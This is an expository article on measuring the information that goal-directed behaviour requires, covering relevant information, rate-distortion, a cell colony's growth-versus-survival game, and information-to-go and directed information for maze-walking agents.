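# How much information goal-directed behavior requires

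## What it means to count the bits a goal requires

An agent pursuing a goal needs information about its circumstances so that it can fit its actions to them. A thermostat has to register whether the room is colder than its setting, and a driver has to take in far more. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Decision theory measures how well an agent does by the reward it collects. Using both, we can define the information a goal requires as the smallest number of bits that must pass from the world into the agent's actions for it to earn a given reward.

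In this literature, an agent is anything that senses and acts, from a bacterium to a computer program. The smallest number of bits an agent needs to achieve a goal is called relevant information, which might also measure how goal-directed a system is.

### The perception-action loop

The basic model is a cycle. At each moment the world is in some state. That state determines, perhaps with some noise, what the agent's sensors register. The sensor reading and the agent's earlier memory together determine its new memory, the memory determines the action, and the action and the present state of the world together determine the next state of the world. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, draw the loop in this way as a causal network, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects:

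world → sensor → memory → action → next world

Two more arrows link each memory to the next and each world state to the next. Information theory applies because every arrow is also a communication channel. The agent receives information about the world through its sensors and sends information back into the world through its actions.

Most of the theory uses a smaller loop, which leaves out memory and merges world and sensor into a single state, S, on the assumption that the agent could in principle observe everything. Tishby and Polani use this loop in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* and leave the full one to later work. With full access, only the agent's own rule of action limits how much information reaches its actions, so the count of bits reflects the task. When sensors hide part of the world, an agent may get too little reward because it cannot see enough or because it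 makes poor use of what it sees, and it is hard to tell which. The merger does lose some generality, although Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) say in *What do You Want to do Today?* that it does not. An agent that sees only part of its world often has to remember what it saw earlier, which the smaller loop does not allow.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

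H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because the guess "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the result, but misreads it one time in ten. The report reduces uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. For an agent, I(S;A) therefore measures both how much actions depend on states and how much an onlooker could learn about the state by watching the actions.

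Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. If you toss two fair coins, neither result reveals anything about the other, so their mutual information is zero. But someone who already knows whether the coins match can work out the first from the second, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. Background knowledge can also lower the amount, since a report of a coin toss gives no information to someone who has already seen the result.

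The last of these measures is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits paid for describing one distribution with a code made for another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

A code made for a fair coin uses one bit per toss. The best code for the bent coin uses 0.47 bits per toss over a long run, so using the fair coin's code on the bent coin wastes 0.53 bits per toss. Using the bent coin's code on a fair coin wastes 0.74. The divergence depends on which distribution is the true one, and it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to something that happens.

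Mutual information is itself an average of KL divergences. With π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and p(a) for how often it takes that action overall,

I(S;A) = Σ p(s) D(π(a|s) ‖ p(a))

An agent uses information, on this measure, to the extent that its behavior in particular states departs from its average behavior.

### Rewards, policies and the Bellman equation

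The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s,a,s′) for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The rule π(a|s) is the agent's policy. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows the policy. Adding up rewards over every possible future would be laborious, but the value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

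V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + V(s′)]

The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the expected value of the state it leads to. Many versions of this definition multiply the next state's value, V(s′), by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

A goal requires information only when the best action differs between states. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with the goal in the right-hand cell and a reward of −1 for every time step. If the agent always steps right, the middle cell has a value of −1 and the left-hand cell a value of −2. If it steps right half the time and otherwise stays put, the values are −2 and −4. The first policy is the best possible, and it uses no information because the action is the same in every cell. If the goal is instead in the middle and the agent starts at either end with equal probability, the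 best policy steps right from the left end and left from the right end, which uses 1 bit.

The usual theory of Markov decision processes does not account for this difference. As Tishby and Polani point out, a task in that theory counts as solved once someone has found an optimal policy, no matter how much information processing it takes to carry that policy out.

### How few bits will do if some error is allowed

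Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can describe a source when the description may contain some error. Perfect compression is the special case of zero error (Cover and Thomas, 1991, *Elements of Information Theory*). A crude way to compress a long run of fair coin tosses is to record every second toss and guess the rest, which takes half a bit per toss and gets a quarter of the tosses wrong. If a share D of the tosses may be wrong, for D up to one half, the fewest bits per toss that any code can achieve is R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. At half a bit per toss, the best codes get only 11% of the tosses wrong.

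The same mathematics applies to behavior, with the state as the source, the action as the description and lost reward as the error. The coin also shows the typical pattern of diminishing returns. The first tenth of a bit raises the share of correct tosses from 50% to 68%, while the last tenth raises it from 98.7% to 100%. Shannon's coding theorems, however, concern very long sequences, and an agent may act only a few times. To address this, Tishby and Polani suggest imagining either that the task restarts endlessly or that many separate decisions share one pool of processing capacity. They expect tight bounds under either reading but do not prove them.

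### Information available, used, needed and valued

"The information an agent needs" can mean several different quantities, as a small example shows. A bird faces two feeders. A fair coin flip decides which one holds ten seeds, and the other is empty. A lamp lights up over the full feeder in one of four equally likely colors, and the color is unrelated to the food. The bird can fly left or right, and fast or slowly, but its speed doesn't affect what it eats.

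The information available to the sensors is the mutual information between the world and what the sensors register. For a bird that sees the lamp perfectly, this is 3 bits, one for its side and two for its color.

The information a bird uses is I(S;A) under the policy it actually follows. A bird that flies to the lit feeder at a constant speed uses 1 bit. A bird that also flies fast toward red or yellow lamps and slowly toward blue or green ones uses 2 bits but eats no more.

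The minimum is the smallest I(S;A) of any policy that earns a given reward. It depends on the task and the level of reward, not on what a particular bird does. An average of ten seeds requires 1 bit. An average of nine requires 0.53 bits, the same as a record of coin tosses with one error in ten. An average of five requires no information, since the bird can earn it by always flying left.

The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced a "value of information" in 1966, measured in utility rather than bits. It is the increase in an agent's best expected reward from learning some variable before deciding. Learning the side raises the bird's expected meal from five seeds to ten, so it is worth five seeds. Learning the color is worth nothing, although the color carries twice as many bits. If the feeder held twenty seeds, the value of learning the side would double, but a perfect choice would still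 require one bit.

The physicist Ruslan Stratonovich brought the two scales together in the 1960s. Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024), in *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, set out the resulting theory. Let U(I) be the highest expected utility attainable when the mutual information between the unknown variable and the response is at most I. The value of that amount of information is then

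V(I) = U(I) − U(0)

For the bird, the first half bit is worth about 3.9 seeds and the second only about 1.1. Inverting the function gives the minimum information needed to reach a given expected utility. The same theory applies to estimation. When the unknown quantity follows a bell curve, each additional bit can at most halve the typical error of the estimate.

Stratonovich also considered a stricter version that limits the number of distinct messages. For a single bird, that number can be one (zero bits) or two (one bit), so this version has no policy at half a bit, whereas the mutual-information version allows the bird to follow the lamp only some of the time. According to Belavkin and colleagues, the main result of the theory is that the two versions agree asymptotically, which is useful in practice because mutual information is much easier to compute.

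Sledge and Príncipe (2022), in *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply Stratonovich's criterion to programs that learn video games. The limit on information controls how much the program explores. In these games, unlike in the bird's task, each action changes which states the program will meet next, so the distribution of states also depends on the policy.

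### Why organisms might economize on information

Animals need energy to take in and process information. Van Dijk and colleagues cite estimates that the retina accounts for 10% of a resting blowfly's energy consumption, and the brain for 20% of a person's. From this they infer what they call the information parsimony hypothesis, that organisms should take in and process only the information they need, because those that waste energy on useless processing will lose out to those that don't. Evolution should also remove unused capacity, as it has with the eyes of cave-dwelling fish, so that organisms often work close to the limit of their capacity.

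In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) compared how much information flies' light-sensing cells carry with how much energy they use. They recorded the cells' voltage in four species while a light flickered at random, separated signal from noise, and calculated the information rate in bits per second. They also estimated how many molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, each cell consumed, based on its electrical properties. The highest rates ranged from about 200 bits per second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to 955 in a blowfly and 1,130 in a fleshfly. A fivefold increase in information rate came with a 25-fold increase in energy consumption. A blowfly cell in bright light used about 7 billion ATP molecules per second, or about 7 million per bit.

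About a fifth of the energy the cell uses in daylight goes to keeping it ready to signal, and the cell uses this energy even in the dark. In the blowfly, this standby use is about 2% of the resting metabolic rate, which is consistent with the 10% that van Dijk and colleagues cite for the whole retina. Niven and colleagues conclude that excess capacity carries a heavy energy penalty, and that evolution will tend to reduce capacity to what the animal's visual behavior requires. Their evidence bears on only part of the parsimony hypothesis, because the information rates include everything a cell signals about the light, whether or not the fly acts on it. The rates don't show whether a fly's choices use close to the minimum information needed.

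Physics does not require nerve cells to use as much energy as they do. Landauer's bound is the least energy that erasing one bit must dissipate at a given temperature, and nerve cells operate several orders of magnitude above such limits. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, decode their instructions using energy within a factor of about ten of the bound, according to work cited in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025). Fiderer, Barth and colleagues also analyze how much useful energy an agent can extract from its surroundings. A device that passively reads a tape of symbols must predict well to be efficient. But when actions influence later observations, they find that the most efficient agents have to balance prediction against forgetting, and that agents that retain everything useful for prediction generally waste energy.

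## A cell colony choosing between growth and survival

An organism can reduce the information it uses only so far before its behavior gets worse. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001) proposed a way to calculate this limit. They defined information about the world as relevant if an agent needs it to pick the best action, and counted only those bits. Shannon's theory, by contrast, counts all the bits in a signal, regardless of what the signal means or whether anyone can use it.

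Their calculation starts from a utility U(s,a), a number for how good action a is in state s. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest utility. If several actions tie, it picks among them with equal probability. The relevant information is I(S;A) under the resulting policy.

In *Information-Theoretic Models of Social Interaction*, Salge illustrates the idea with small payoff tables. Suppose the world has four equally likely states. If each state has its own best action, the agent needs 2 bits. If one action is best in two of the states and another is best in the other two, it needs 1 bit. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, gives the general rule that an agent can treat two states as one exactly when they have the same best action. The number of actions therefore limits the information needed, so an agent with two options never needs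 more than 1 bit per decision, however complicated its world.

### Near-ties and exact ties

In 2006, Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues corrected two flaws in this definition in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*. They illustrate one flaw with a quiz show in which a candidate chooses between two doors, and the prize is equally likely to be behind either. If the right door pays 100,000 and the other pays nothing, the candidate needs 1 bit to choose well. If the other door pays 99,999 instead, the 2001 definition still gives 1 bit because it allows only the strictly best action, even though picking at random would lose only half a unit on average. For an organism whose processing capacity is scarcer than its food, a sensible measure would give close to zero bits in the second case.

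The other flaw concerns exact ties. If two states are equally likely, action 1 may be the only best action in state 1 but tie with action 2 in state 2. An agent that splits its choices evenly in state 2 uses 0.31 bits, because its actions reveal something about the state. An agent that takes action 1 in both states does just as well and uses no information. Finding the minimum requires coordinating choices across states, which the even split does not do.

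The corrected definition deals with both flaws. Relevant information is now the smallest I(S;A) of any policy that reaches a stated level of expected utility Û:

minimize I(S;A) over π(a|s), subject to E[U(S,A)] ≥ Û

Here E[U(S,A)] = Σ p(s) π(a|s) U(s,a), summed over all states and actions. If Û is the highest level attainable, the agent must take a best action in every state, and where several tie, minimizing information determines how it chooses among them. If Û is slightly lower, the agent can also ignore differences between states that barely affect utility. Solving the problem for every Û gives the trade-off curve. As Salge notes, higher utility never requires less information than lower utility, and the curve always includes a point at zero bits, since an agent can ignore the state.

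### Deriving the best policy for a given number of bits

A Lagrange multiplier turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

minimize I(S;A) − β E[U(S,A)]

The trade-off parameter β sets how much information the agent will use to gain one more unit of utility. At β = 0, the agent only minimizes the information it uses, and as β approaches infinity, it takes only the best actions. Each value of β corresponds to a point on the trade-off curve.

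What makes the minimization awkward is that the policy enters I(S;A) twice, once through the probabilities π(a|s) in each state and once through the overall frequency of each action, π̄(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s). The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists use to compute rate-distortion curves, gets around this by putting a freely chosen distribution q(a) in place of π̄(a). For any q,

Σ p(s) D(π(a|s) ‖ q(a)) = I(S;A) + D(π̄ ‖ q)

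The last term is zero when q equals π̄ and positive otherwise, so for a given policy, the sum is smallest when q is the policy's own average behavior. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (2025) proves the same step for systems with continuous states and actions.

Now hold q constant and improve the policy. Each state becomes a separate problem, which is to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that minimize

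Σₐ π(a|s) [ln(π(a|s)/q(a)) − βU(s,a)]

Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, makes ln(π(a|s)/q(a)) equal to βU(s,a) minus a constant. Hence

π(a|s) = q(a) exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of q(a) exp(βU(s,a)) over all actions. The algorithm alternates between the two steps. It computes the policy from q, replaces q with the policy's average behavior, and repeats until neither changes. At that point q = π̄, and the solution has the form

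π(a|s) ∝ π̄(a) exp(βU(s,a))

The agent starts from its habits, π̄(a), and shifts probability toward actions that are good in the current state. β sets how far it shifts. An action with zero probability in q can never gain any, so the starting q must give nonzero probability to every action the solution might need. If it does, the iteration reaches the global optimum for a single decision, according to *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling* (2018).

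Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, it measures information in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose two states are equally likely, and an agent earns 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, the solution names each state half the time overall, so π̄ is ½ for both actions and cancels out. The chance of being right is then

e^β / (e^β + 1)

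which is 90% when e^β = 9, or β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. This is the bird's choice between two feeders again, so 90% accuracy uses 1 − h(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits, where h(0.9) is the entropy of the bent coin. A smaller β of 1 gives 73% accuracy for 0.16 bits, and β = ln 99 gives 99% accuracy for 0.92 bits.

The algorithm converges quickly even from a poor start. If q at first puts 80% on naming state 1, the policy step at β = ln 9 makes the agent name state 1 with probability 97% when the state is 1 and 31% when it is not. The average, 64%, becomes the new q for naming state 1. Further rounds bring it to 55%, 52% and 51%, approaching 50%.

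β is also the slope of the trade-off curve. In bits, ln 9 nats is about 3.17, so at 90% accuracy one more percentage point costs roughly 0.03 bits. At 99% the slope is about twice as steep.

The same formula applies to the quiz show, where only the difference between the two payoffs matters. If β is set so that the candidate chooses a prize of 100,000 over nothing 99% of the time, the candidate uses 0.92 bits. With the same β and payoffs of 100,000 and 99,999, the candidate chooses almost at random and uses less than a billionth of a bit.

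### The colony's game

Polani and colleagues applied the method to a problem that early multicellular life may have faced. Like some slime molds and algae, a colony of cells must reach a certain size before it can reproduce. Until then, it has to divide its cells between growth and survival. Growing is risky, but waiting also has drawbacks, and it is unclear how much a loose group of cells could detect about its own size.

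The colony has s cells and sporulates, meaning that it releases spores and so succeeds, once it has 100 or more. At each step it invests a number of cells, a, in growth. With probability 0.4 the invested cells double, and with probability 0.6 they all die. The other s − a cells stay safe from this gamble but lose a fixed share δ to decay. The next size is therefore

(1 − δ)(s − a) + 2a with probability 0.4
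(1 − δ)(s − a) with probability 0.6

The game ends when the colony sporulates or has no cells left.

With no decay, a colony of 60 cells can invest 40 and either reach 100 or fall to 20. If half of the waiting cells die at each step, the same investment would bring it to at most 90. It could instead invest 48, which leads to either 102 cells or 6. A colony that invests no cells can't grow.

The state s is the colony's size, the action a is the number of cells invested, and the value of a size is the probability that a colony of that size eventually sporulates. Unlike a quiz-show payoff, the utility of an investment, U(s,a), depends on what the colony will do afterward. Investing 40 of 60 cells is better if the colony would make good use of the 20 it might have left. So U and the policy depend on each other.

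Polani and colleagues handle this by alternating between two calculations. For a given policy, they apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values V(s) settle. From these they compute the utility of each investment, the probability of sporulating if the colony makes that investment now and follows the policy afterward:

U(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + V(s′)]

The reward R is 1 for reaching the threshold and 0 otherwise. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm then finds a new policy for these utilities and the chosen β. This policy gives new values, and the cycle repeats until the changes in value sum to less than 0.00001 across all colony sizes. For nearly optimal play, β is set to 100,000.

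### How many bits the colony needs

Polani and colleagues treat all colony sizes as equally likely, so knowing the exact size would take about 6.6 bits. Their results below are averaged over sizes.

| Decay per step | Policy | Chance of sporulating | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Optimal | 0.40 | 3.70 bits |
| 0.1 | Optimal | 0.35 | 5.36 bits |
| 0.5 | Optimal | 0.28 | 4.84 bits |
| 0.5 | β = 100 | 0.27 | 1.73 bits |
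| 0.5 | Almost no information | 0.20 | About 0 bits |

The figure is low at zero decay because different investments can be equally good. Without decay, the game is the same as the gambler's problem, a textbook exercise in which someone bets repeatedly at unfavorable odds until they reach a target or go broke. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) solves it exactly and shows that betting as much as is useful every time is optimal, but that smaller bets can be equally good. For example, a colony of 13 can invest all 13 cells and end up with 26 or none, or invest 12 and end up with 25 or 1. Either way, it has a 6.5% chance of eventually sporulating.

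These ties greatly affect the bit count. A colony that always makes the largest useful investment chooses among 50 different amounts and uses 5.64 bits. One that always makes the smallest of the tied investments is equally likely to succeed but uses only 14 amounts. It invests each amount from 1 to 12 at eight colony sizes, 25 at two sizes, and 50 at one. Its actions have an entropy of 3.70 bits, which matches the table. Walsh breaks ties by a fixed rule before sorting states into groups that share an action, and in this game the choice of rule can change the count by almost 2 bits.

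With decay, the optimal policy has to distinguish more sizes, probably because cells that wait for another round may die, so small investments no longer do as well as large ones. But a harder task doesn't always require more information. A colony that loses half its waiting cells at each step succeeds less often than one that loses a tenth, yet its best policy uses fewer bits.

At a decay of 0.5, giving up 0.01 of the chance of success cuts the information used by 64%, from 4.84 bits to 1.73, so most of the detail in the optimal policy adds very little to that chance. Even with almost no information about its size, the colony keeps more than 70% of the best possible chance. If the model is right, a cell aggregate that could barely register its own size would therefore still keep most of its chance of success.

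A colony that always tried to invest 50 cells would achieve about the 0.20 in the last row, because half of the possible sizes are at least 50 and a colony that large would have a 0.4 chance. But a smaller colony cannot invest 50 cells, and Polani and colleagues do not explain how their model treats such attempts. If the rules forbid them, the colony must at least detect whether it has 50 cells, which takes about 1 bit.

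Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, had the same problem with an agent finding its way across a grid. At low β, the agent's policy could give some probability to moves that were unavailable in its current cell. They added a large penalty that removes such moves from the default before the agent chooses. In effect, the agent knows which moves are available, but this knowledge isn't counted as information it uses.

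### What the figures depend on

Relevant information depends on how often each state is assumed to occur. In the two-state example, 90% accuracy required 0.53 bits because the states were equally likely. If one state occurs 90% of the time, an agent that always names that state is right 90% of the time and uses no information.

The colony's figures have the same weakness. Polani and colleagues point out that colonies that begin as a single cell would need a different distribution of sizes. The calculation also holds the distribution constant, although a real colony's policy affects which sizes it passes through. With no decay, a colony that starts with 25 cells and always invests all of them decides only at 25 and 50 cells. It uses about 0.86 bits per decision, far less than the 3.70 in the table. If the action were the share of cells invested instead of the number, the colony would use no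 information, because it would invest 100% at both sizes.

The count also covers only one decision at a time. Small investments require fewer bits at each step, but they can prolong the game, and the colony needs information at every step. *A space of goals* (2021) describes relevant information as a single-decision version of information-to-go, which adds up the information needed over time.

Polani and colleagues don't count how much information an agent must acquire to choose an action, which can be more than the action reflects. Suppose the quiz-show prize is behind the left door when two fair coins match and behind the right door when they don't. The correct choice carries only 1 bit, but the candidate has to look at both coins, which takes 2. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025), an economics paper, accounts for the difference by adding the mutual information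 between the two things learned, given the action. In the example, this term is 1 bit.

Poor sensors also increase the information an agent needs. Salge proves that an agent with limited sensors needs at least as much information from them as an agent with full access would need from the world, provided that it can reach the same level of reward. If a sensor identifies the state correctly nine times in ten, an agent can be 90% accurate only by following it every time. That takes 1 bit from the sensor, although the agent's actions carry only 0.53 bits about the world.

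Polani and colleagues also had no proof that their double iteration must settle on one solution, though they report that it seemed to in every case they tried. For a single decision, the utilities stay constant while the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm runs, so each step brings it closer to the solution. In the colony's game, every new policy changes the utilities, so the usual proof no longer applies.

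Later work has closed part of the gap. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) proves that a similar iteration converges to the global minimum for the last step of a longer task. *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2025) covers many steps, deriving the best policy for a given default and the best default for a given policy. It leaves to future work whether alternating between the two converges.

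## A walker crossing a maze to a fixed target

The count of bits for the colony covered one decision at a time. A walker crossing a maze makes a series of decisions, and each turn affects which junctions it faces later. A short route with many turns may take more information in total than a long corridor. Tishby and Polani therefore extended the count from a single decision to that decision and everything that happens after it.

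### Routes as codes

The analysis starts from an analogy between routes and messages. Any choice breaks down into yes-or-no decisions. For example, a roundabout can replace a junction of five paths, so that the walker decides at each exit only whether to leave or carry on. With 0 for one option and 1 for the other, a route becomes a string of binary digits. In a maze without chance, the string and the starting point together determine where the walker ends up, as a code word determines a message. The length of the shortest string leading from one place to another is the fewest binary decisions the journey can take.

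The analogy is looser when moves can go wrong, because the same string may then lead to different places. It is also looser when the task has no end, such as staying alive. In those cases Tishby and Polani count the expected number of bits. The length of a string also does not reflect any regularity in it. Turning left at three junctions and turning left, right and left both take three-digit strings, but the first needs only one rule, "always turn left".

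### Information-to-go

Information-to-go takes regularity into account by comparing the walker's future with a simple prior, a guess made without knowing where the walker is. If the walker takes action a in state s, its information-to-go is

J(s,a) = E log₂ [ p(s₁,a₁,s₂,a₂,… | s,a) / (p₀(s₁) π̄(a₁) p₀(s₂) π̄(a₂) …) ]

where E is the average over possible futures. The top of the fraction is the probability of a particular future, given the maze and the policy. The bottom is its probability under the prior, which treats every step as a fresh draw. Tishby and Polani let p₀ give all states the same probability, and π̄(a) is how often the policy takes action a, averaged over those states. J is thus the KL divergence between the walker's actual future and the prior.

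Each new state depends only on the previous state and action, so the logarithm splits into one piece per step:

J(s,a) = E[ log₂ (P(s′|s,a)/p₀(s′)) + log₂ (π(a′|s′)/π̄(a′)) + J(s′,a′) ]

This has the form of the Bellman equation, with bits in place of rewards. The first term, the environment's response, measures how much the maze narrows down the walker's next position. The second term, the walker's own decision, measures how far its next action departs from its average action.

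In a maze with three junctions where the correct turns are left, right and left, a walker that always turns correctly goes left two-thirds of the time. Measured against that average, each left turn contributes log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits and the right turn contributes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the agent's part of the information totals about 2.75 bits. If all three correct turns are left, the average action is also left, and the total is 0. These totals include the first turn, which information-to-go leaves out because it is conditioned on the first action.

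The environment's part is the same for both mazes. If the only places are the three junctions and the exit, each has a prior probability of one-quarter. Each correct turn leads to one of them with certainty, which adds 2 bits, or 6 bits over the three turns.

### Free energy and the soft policy

To find the least information-to-go for a given value, Tishby and Polani minimize

F(s,a) = J(s,a) − βU(s,a)

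where U(s,a) is the expected total reward, as for the colony. They call F the free energy, after a quantity in physics in which β corresponds to the inverse of temperature. J and U both obey recursions, so F does too. In nats,

F(s,a) = E[ ln (P(s′|s,a)/p₀(s′)) − βR(s,a,s′) + ln (π(a′|s′)/π̄(a′)) + F(s′,a′) ]

With F and π̄ held constant, choosing the best probabilities in each state is the same problem as the colony's single decision, except that −F(s,a) replaces βU(s,a). The solution has the same form:

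π(a|s) = π̄(a) exp(−F(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy is soft, which means that at any finite β it spreads its probability over several actions. As for the colony, the algorithm alternates between a Bellman-type recursion, here the one for F, and Blahut-Arimoto updates of the policy. In Tishby and Polani's runs it settled on a single policy for every finite β, but they did not prove that it must.

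A maze with two junctions is small enough to solve by hand if we leave out the environment's term. The correct turn is left at one junction and right at the other, and it takes one step. A wrong turn leads into a dead end, and it takes two steps to get back to the same junction. By symmetry, the average action is left half the time. For each junction,

Z = ½ e^(−β) Z(next) + ½ e^(−2β) Z

The second term's share of the total is the probability of a wrong turn, which is therefore ½e^(−2β). The results for the whole maze are:

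| β | Chance of turning correctly | Expected steps | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 82% | 2.9 | 0.76 bits |
| 1 | 93% | 2.3 | 1.38 bits |
| Very large | 100% | 2.0 | 2 bits |

The first three-quarters of a bit save about three steps, and the last 0.6 bits save less than a third of a step.

### The maze experiment

Tishby and Polani's maze is a grid in which the walker starts in the lower left corner and has to reach a target in the upper right. Each step brings a reward of −1 until the walker arrives, after which it stays at the target and receives no further penalty. The value of a policy is therefore minus the expected number of steps to the target.

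At small β, the policy is almost a random walk. The walker eventually stumbles on the target and stays there, but the journey is very long. As β grows, the policy becomes less random and the route shorter. The trade-off curve rises because more information-to-go allows higher value. In the limit of large β, the walker takes a shortest route. Among equally fast policies, the algorithm selects the one with the least information-to-go.

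### Environments in which all information is valuable

Free energy depends on the environment as well as on the policy, so one can also ask which environment would make it smallest. Tishby and Polani call the answer a perfectly adapted environment. Its transitions are

P(s′|s,a) = p₀(s′) exp(βR(s,a,s′)) / Z(s,a)

The more reward an outcome brings, the more likely it is. In most environments, an agent could predict some things about the future that don't affect its reward, like the color of the lamp over the bird's feeder. In a perfectly adapted environment, everything predictable about the future affects reward, so an agent that maximizes its information about the future also maximizes its reward.

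The classic case of such a match is John Kelly's 1956 model of gambling. Before each race, a gambler gets a private tip and then bets all their money at fair odds, dividing it among the horses. With the best bets, each bit of information in the tip doubles the gambler's money per race in the long run.

Adaptation in this sense can make the agent's choice of action irrelevant. If the reward depends only on where the walker ends up, the formula gives the same transitions for every action. Tishby and Polani's maze is not perfectly adapted. Every step before the target carries the same penalty wherever it leads, so the formula would send the walker to a random cell. They suggest that evolution might bring organisms' rewards and surroundings closer to a perfect match, but they leave the question of how close real environments come to future research.

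### Bits the agent never handles, and the choice of prior

Information-to-go counts the environment's bits as well as the agent's, which is a drawback when measuring what a goal requires of an agent. In a maze of N cells where moves never fail, each step adds log₂ N bits to the environment's term, whichever way the walker goes, so a near-random walk keeps only the agent's term low. If the count stops at the target, wandering uses more bits than walking straight there. Archer and colleagues point out in *A space of goals* that an agent minimizing both terms prefers short routes and keeps heading for its goal even under tight limits on information. Some of its apparent pursuit of reward therefore comes from the penalty on information.

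The count also depends on the prior. If the default policy turns left or right with equal probability, three lefts count as 3 bits, the same as left, right, left. Some later versions of the measure use such a default, so they count bits for always turning left, even though the walker can do that without knowing where it is.

Using the walker's average action solves that problem, but the average depends on which states are counted. Suppose the maze with turns left, right and left also has three junctions that the walker never reaches, where its policy is to turn left. If all six junctions count equally, the average action is left five-sixths of the time, and the same walk requires 3.11 bits instead of 2.75. *A space of goals* therefore weights each state by how often the walker is there before it reaches the goal.

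### Directed information

For the agent's part, Tishby and Polani planned to use directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. Ordinary mutual information between a whole sequence of states and a whole sequence of actions counts influence in both directions. If a walker tosses a coin at every junction, its turns determine where it goes, so the two sequences share 1 bit per turn. Yet this is a blind policy, and no information about the maze reaches the walker's actions. Directed information counts only that flow:

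I(S→A) = Σₜ I(S₁,…,Sₜ ; Aₜ | A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits the states so far provide about the next action once all the earlier actions are known. For the coin-tossing walker, every term is zero.

Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, minimize the sum of a task's ordinary cost and a weighted penalty for this flow, or for a version of it calculated using only the last few actions. They prove that, for a given policy, including more past actions in the calculation never increases the measured flow. For example, if a route alternates left and right, each turn carries 1 bit when compared with the average action, but 0 bits when the previous turn is known.

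The maze has a short route with dead ends and a longer, simpler one. Bob knows the maze and directs Alice through it, but is penalized for using information about where Alice is. Alice moves as directed about 80% of the time. With 55 steps available and an information penalty of 10, Bob sends Alice the long way. With a penalty of 1, Bob chooses the short route. Bob also chooses the short route at the higher penalty if the penalty calculation takes the previous instruction into account. How much memory the definition includes can therefore change the best route as well as the number of bits.

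This method doesn't require choosing a prior, because it always compares the policy with its own average behavior. But the problem may have several local solutions. Tanaka and colleagues show this in a two-step task with two states, where each action should match the current state and also becomes the next state. Steering toward either state makes the next decision easier to predict, so that decision requires less information, and there is a local minimum for each state. Their algorithm converges to a local solution, which can depend on where it starts.

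Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, derive a recursion for directed information over an unlimited future. They assume that the agent remembers its previous state and action:

D(s,a) = I(S′;A′|s,a) + E[D(s′,a′)]

The first term measures how much knowing the new state improves a prediction of the next action based on the previous state and action. Subtracting β times the value gives a combined recursion like the one for free energy, but without the environment's term.

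In Tiomkin and Tishby's maze of 625 cells, the walker goes through a narrow door at β = 0.05 but takes a longer way around at β = 0.005. The information it uses peaks at the door and near corners, where a wrong move matters most. Tiomkin and Tishby suggest that a designer should choose a processor that can handle the highest peak, which an average over the journey would not show.

Under their definition, a walker whose moves never fail uses no information, even to cross a complicated maze, because the previous state and action determine the new state and I(S′;A′|s,a) is therefore always zero. The measure covers only what the walker learns from chance events. Their formula for the best policy differs from the definition because it replaces the prediction of the next action with equal probabilities for all actions. It therefore penalizes any departure from random behavior, so the peaks at the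 door may not be peaks of directed information.

### Looking ahead to easier ground

van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, take another way of counting only the agent's bits. They add up the information that the agent is going to use in each state it passes through:

L(s) = H(A) − H(A|s) + E[L(s′)]

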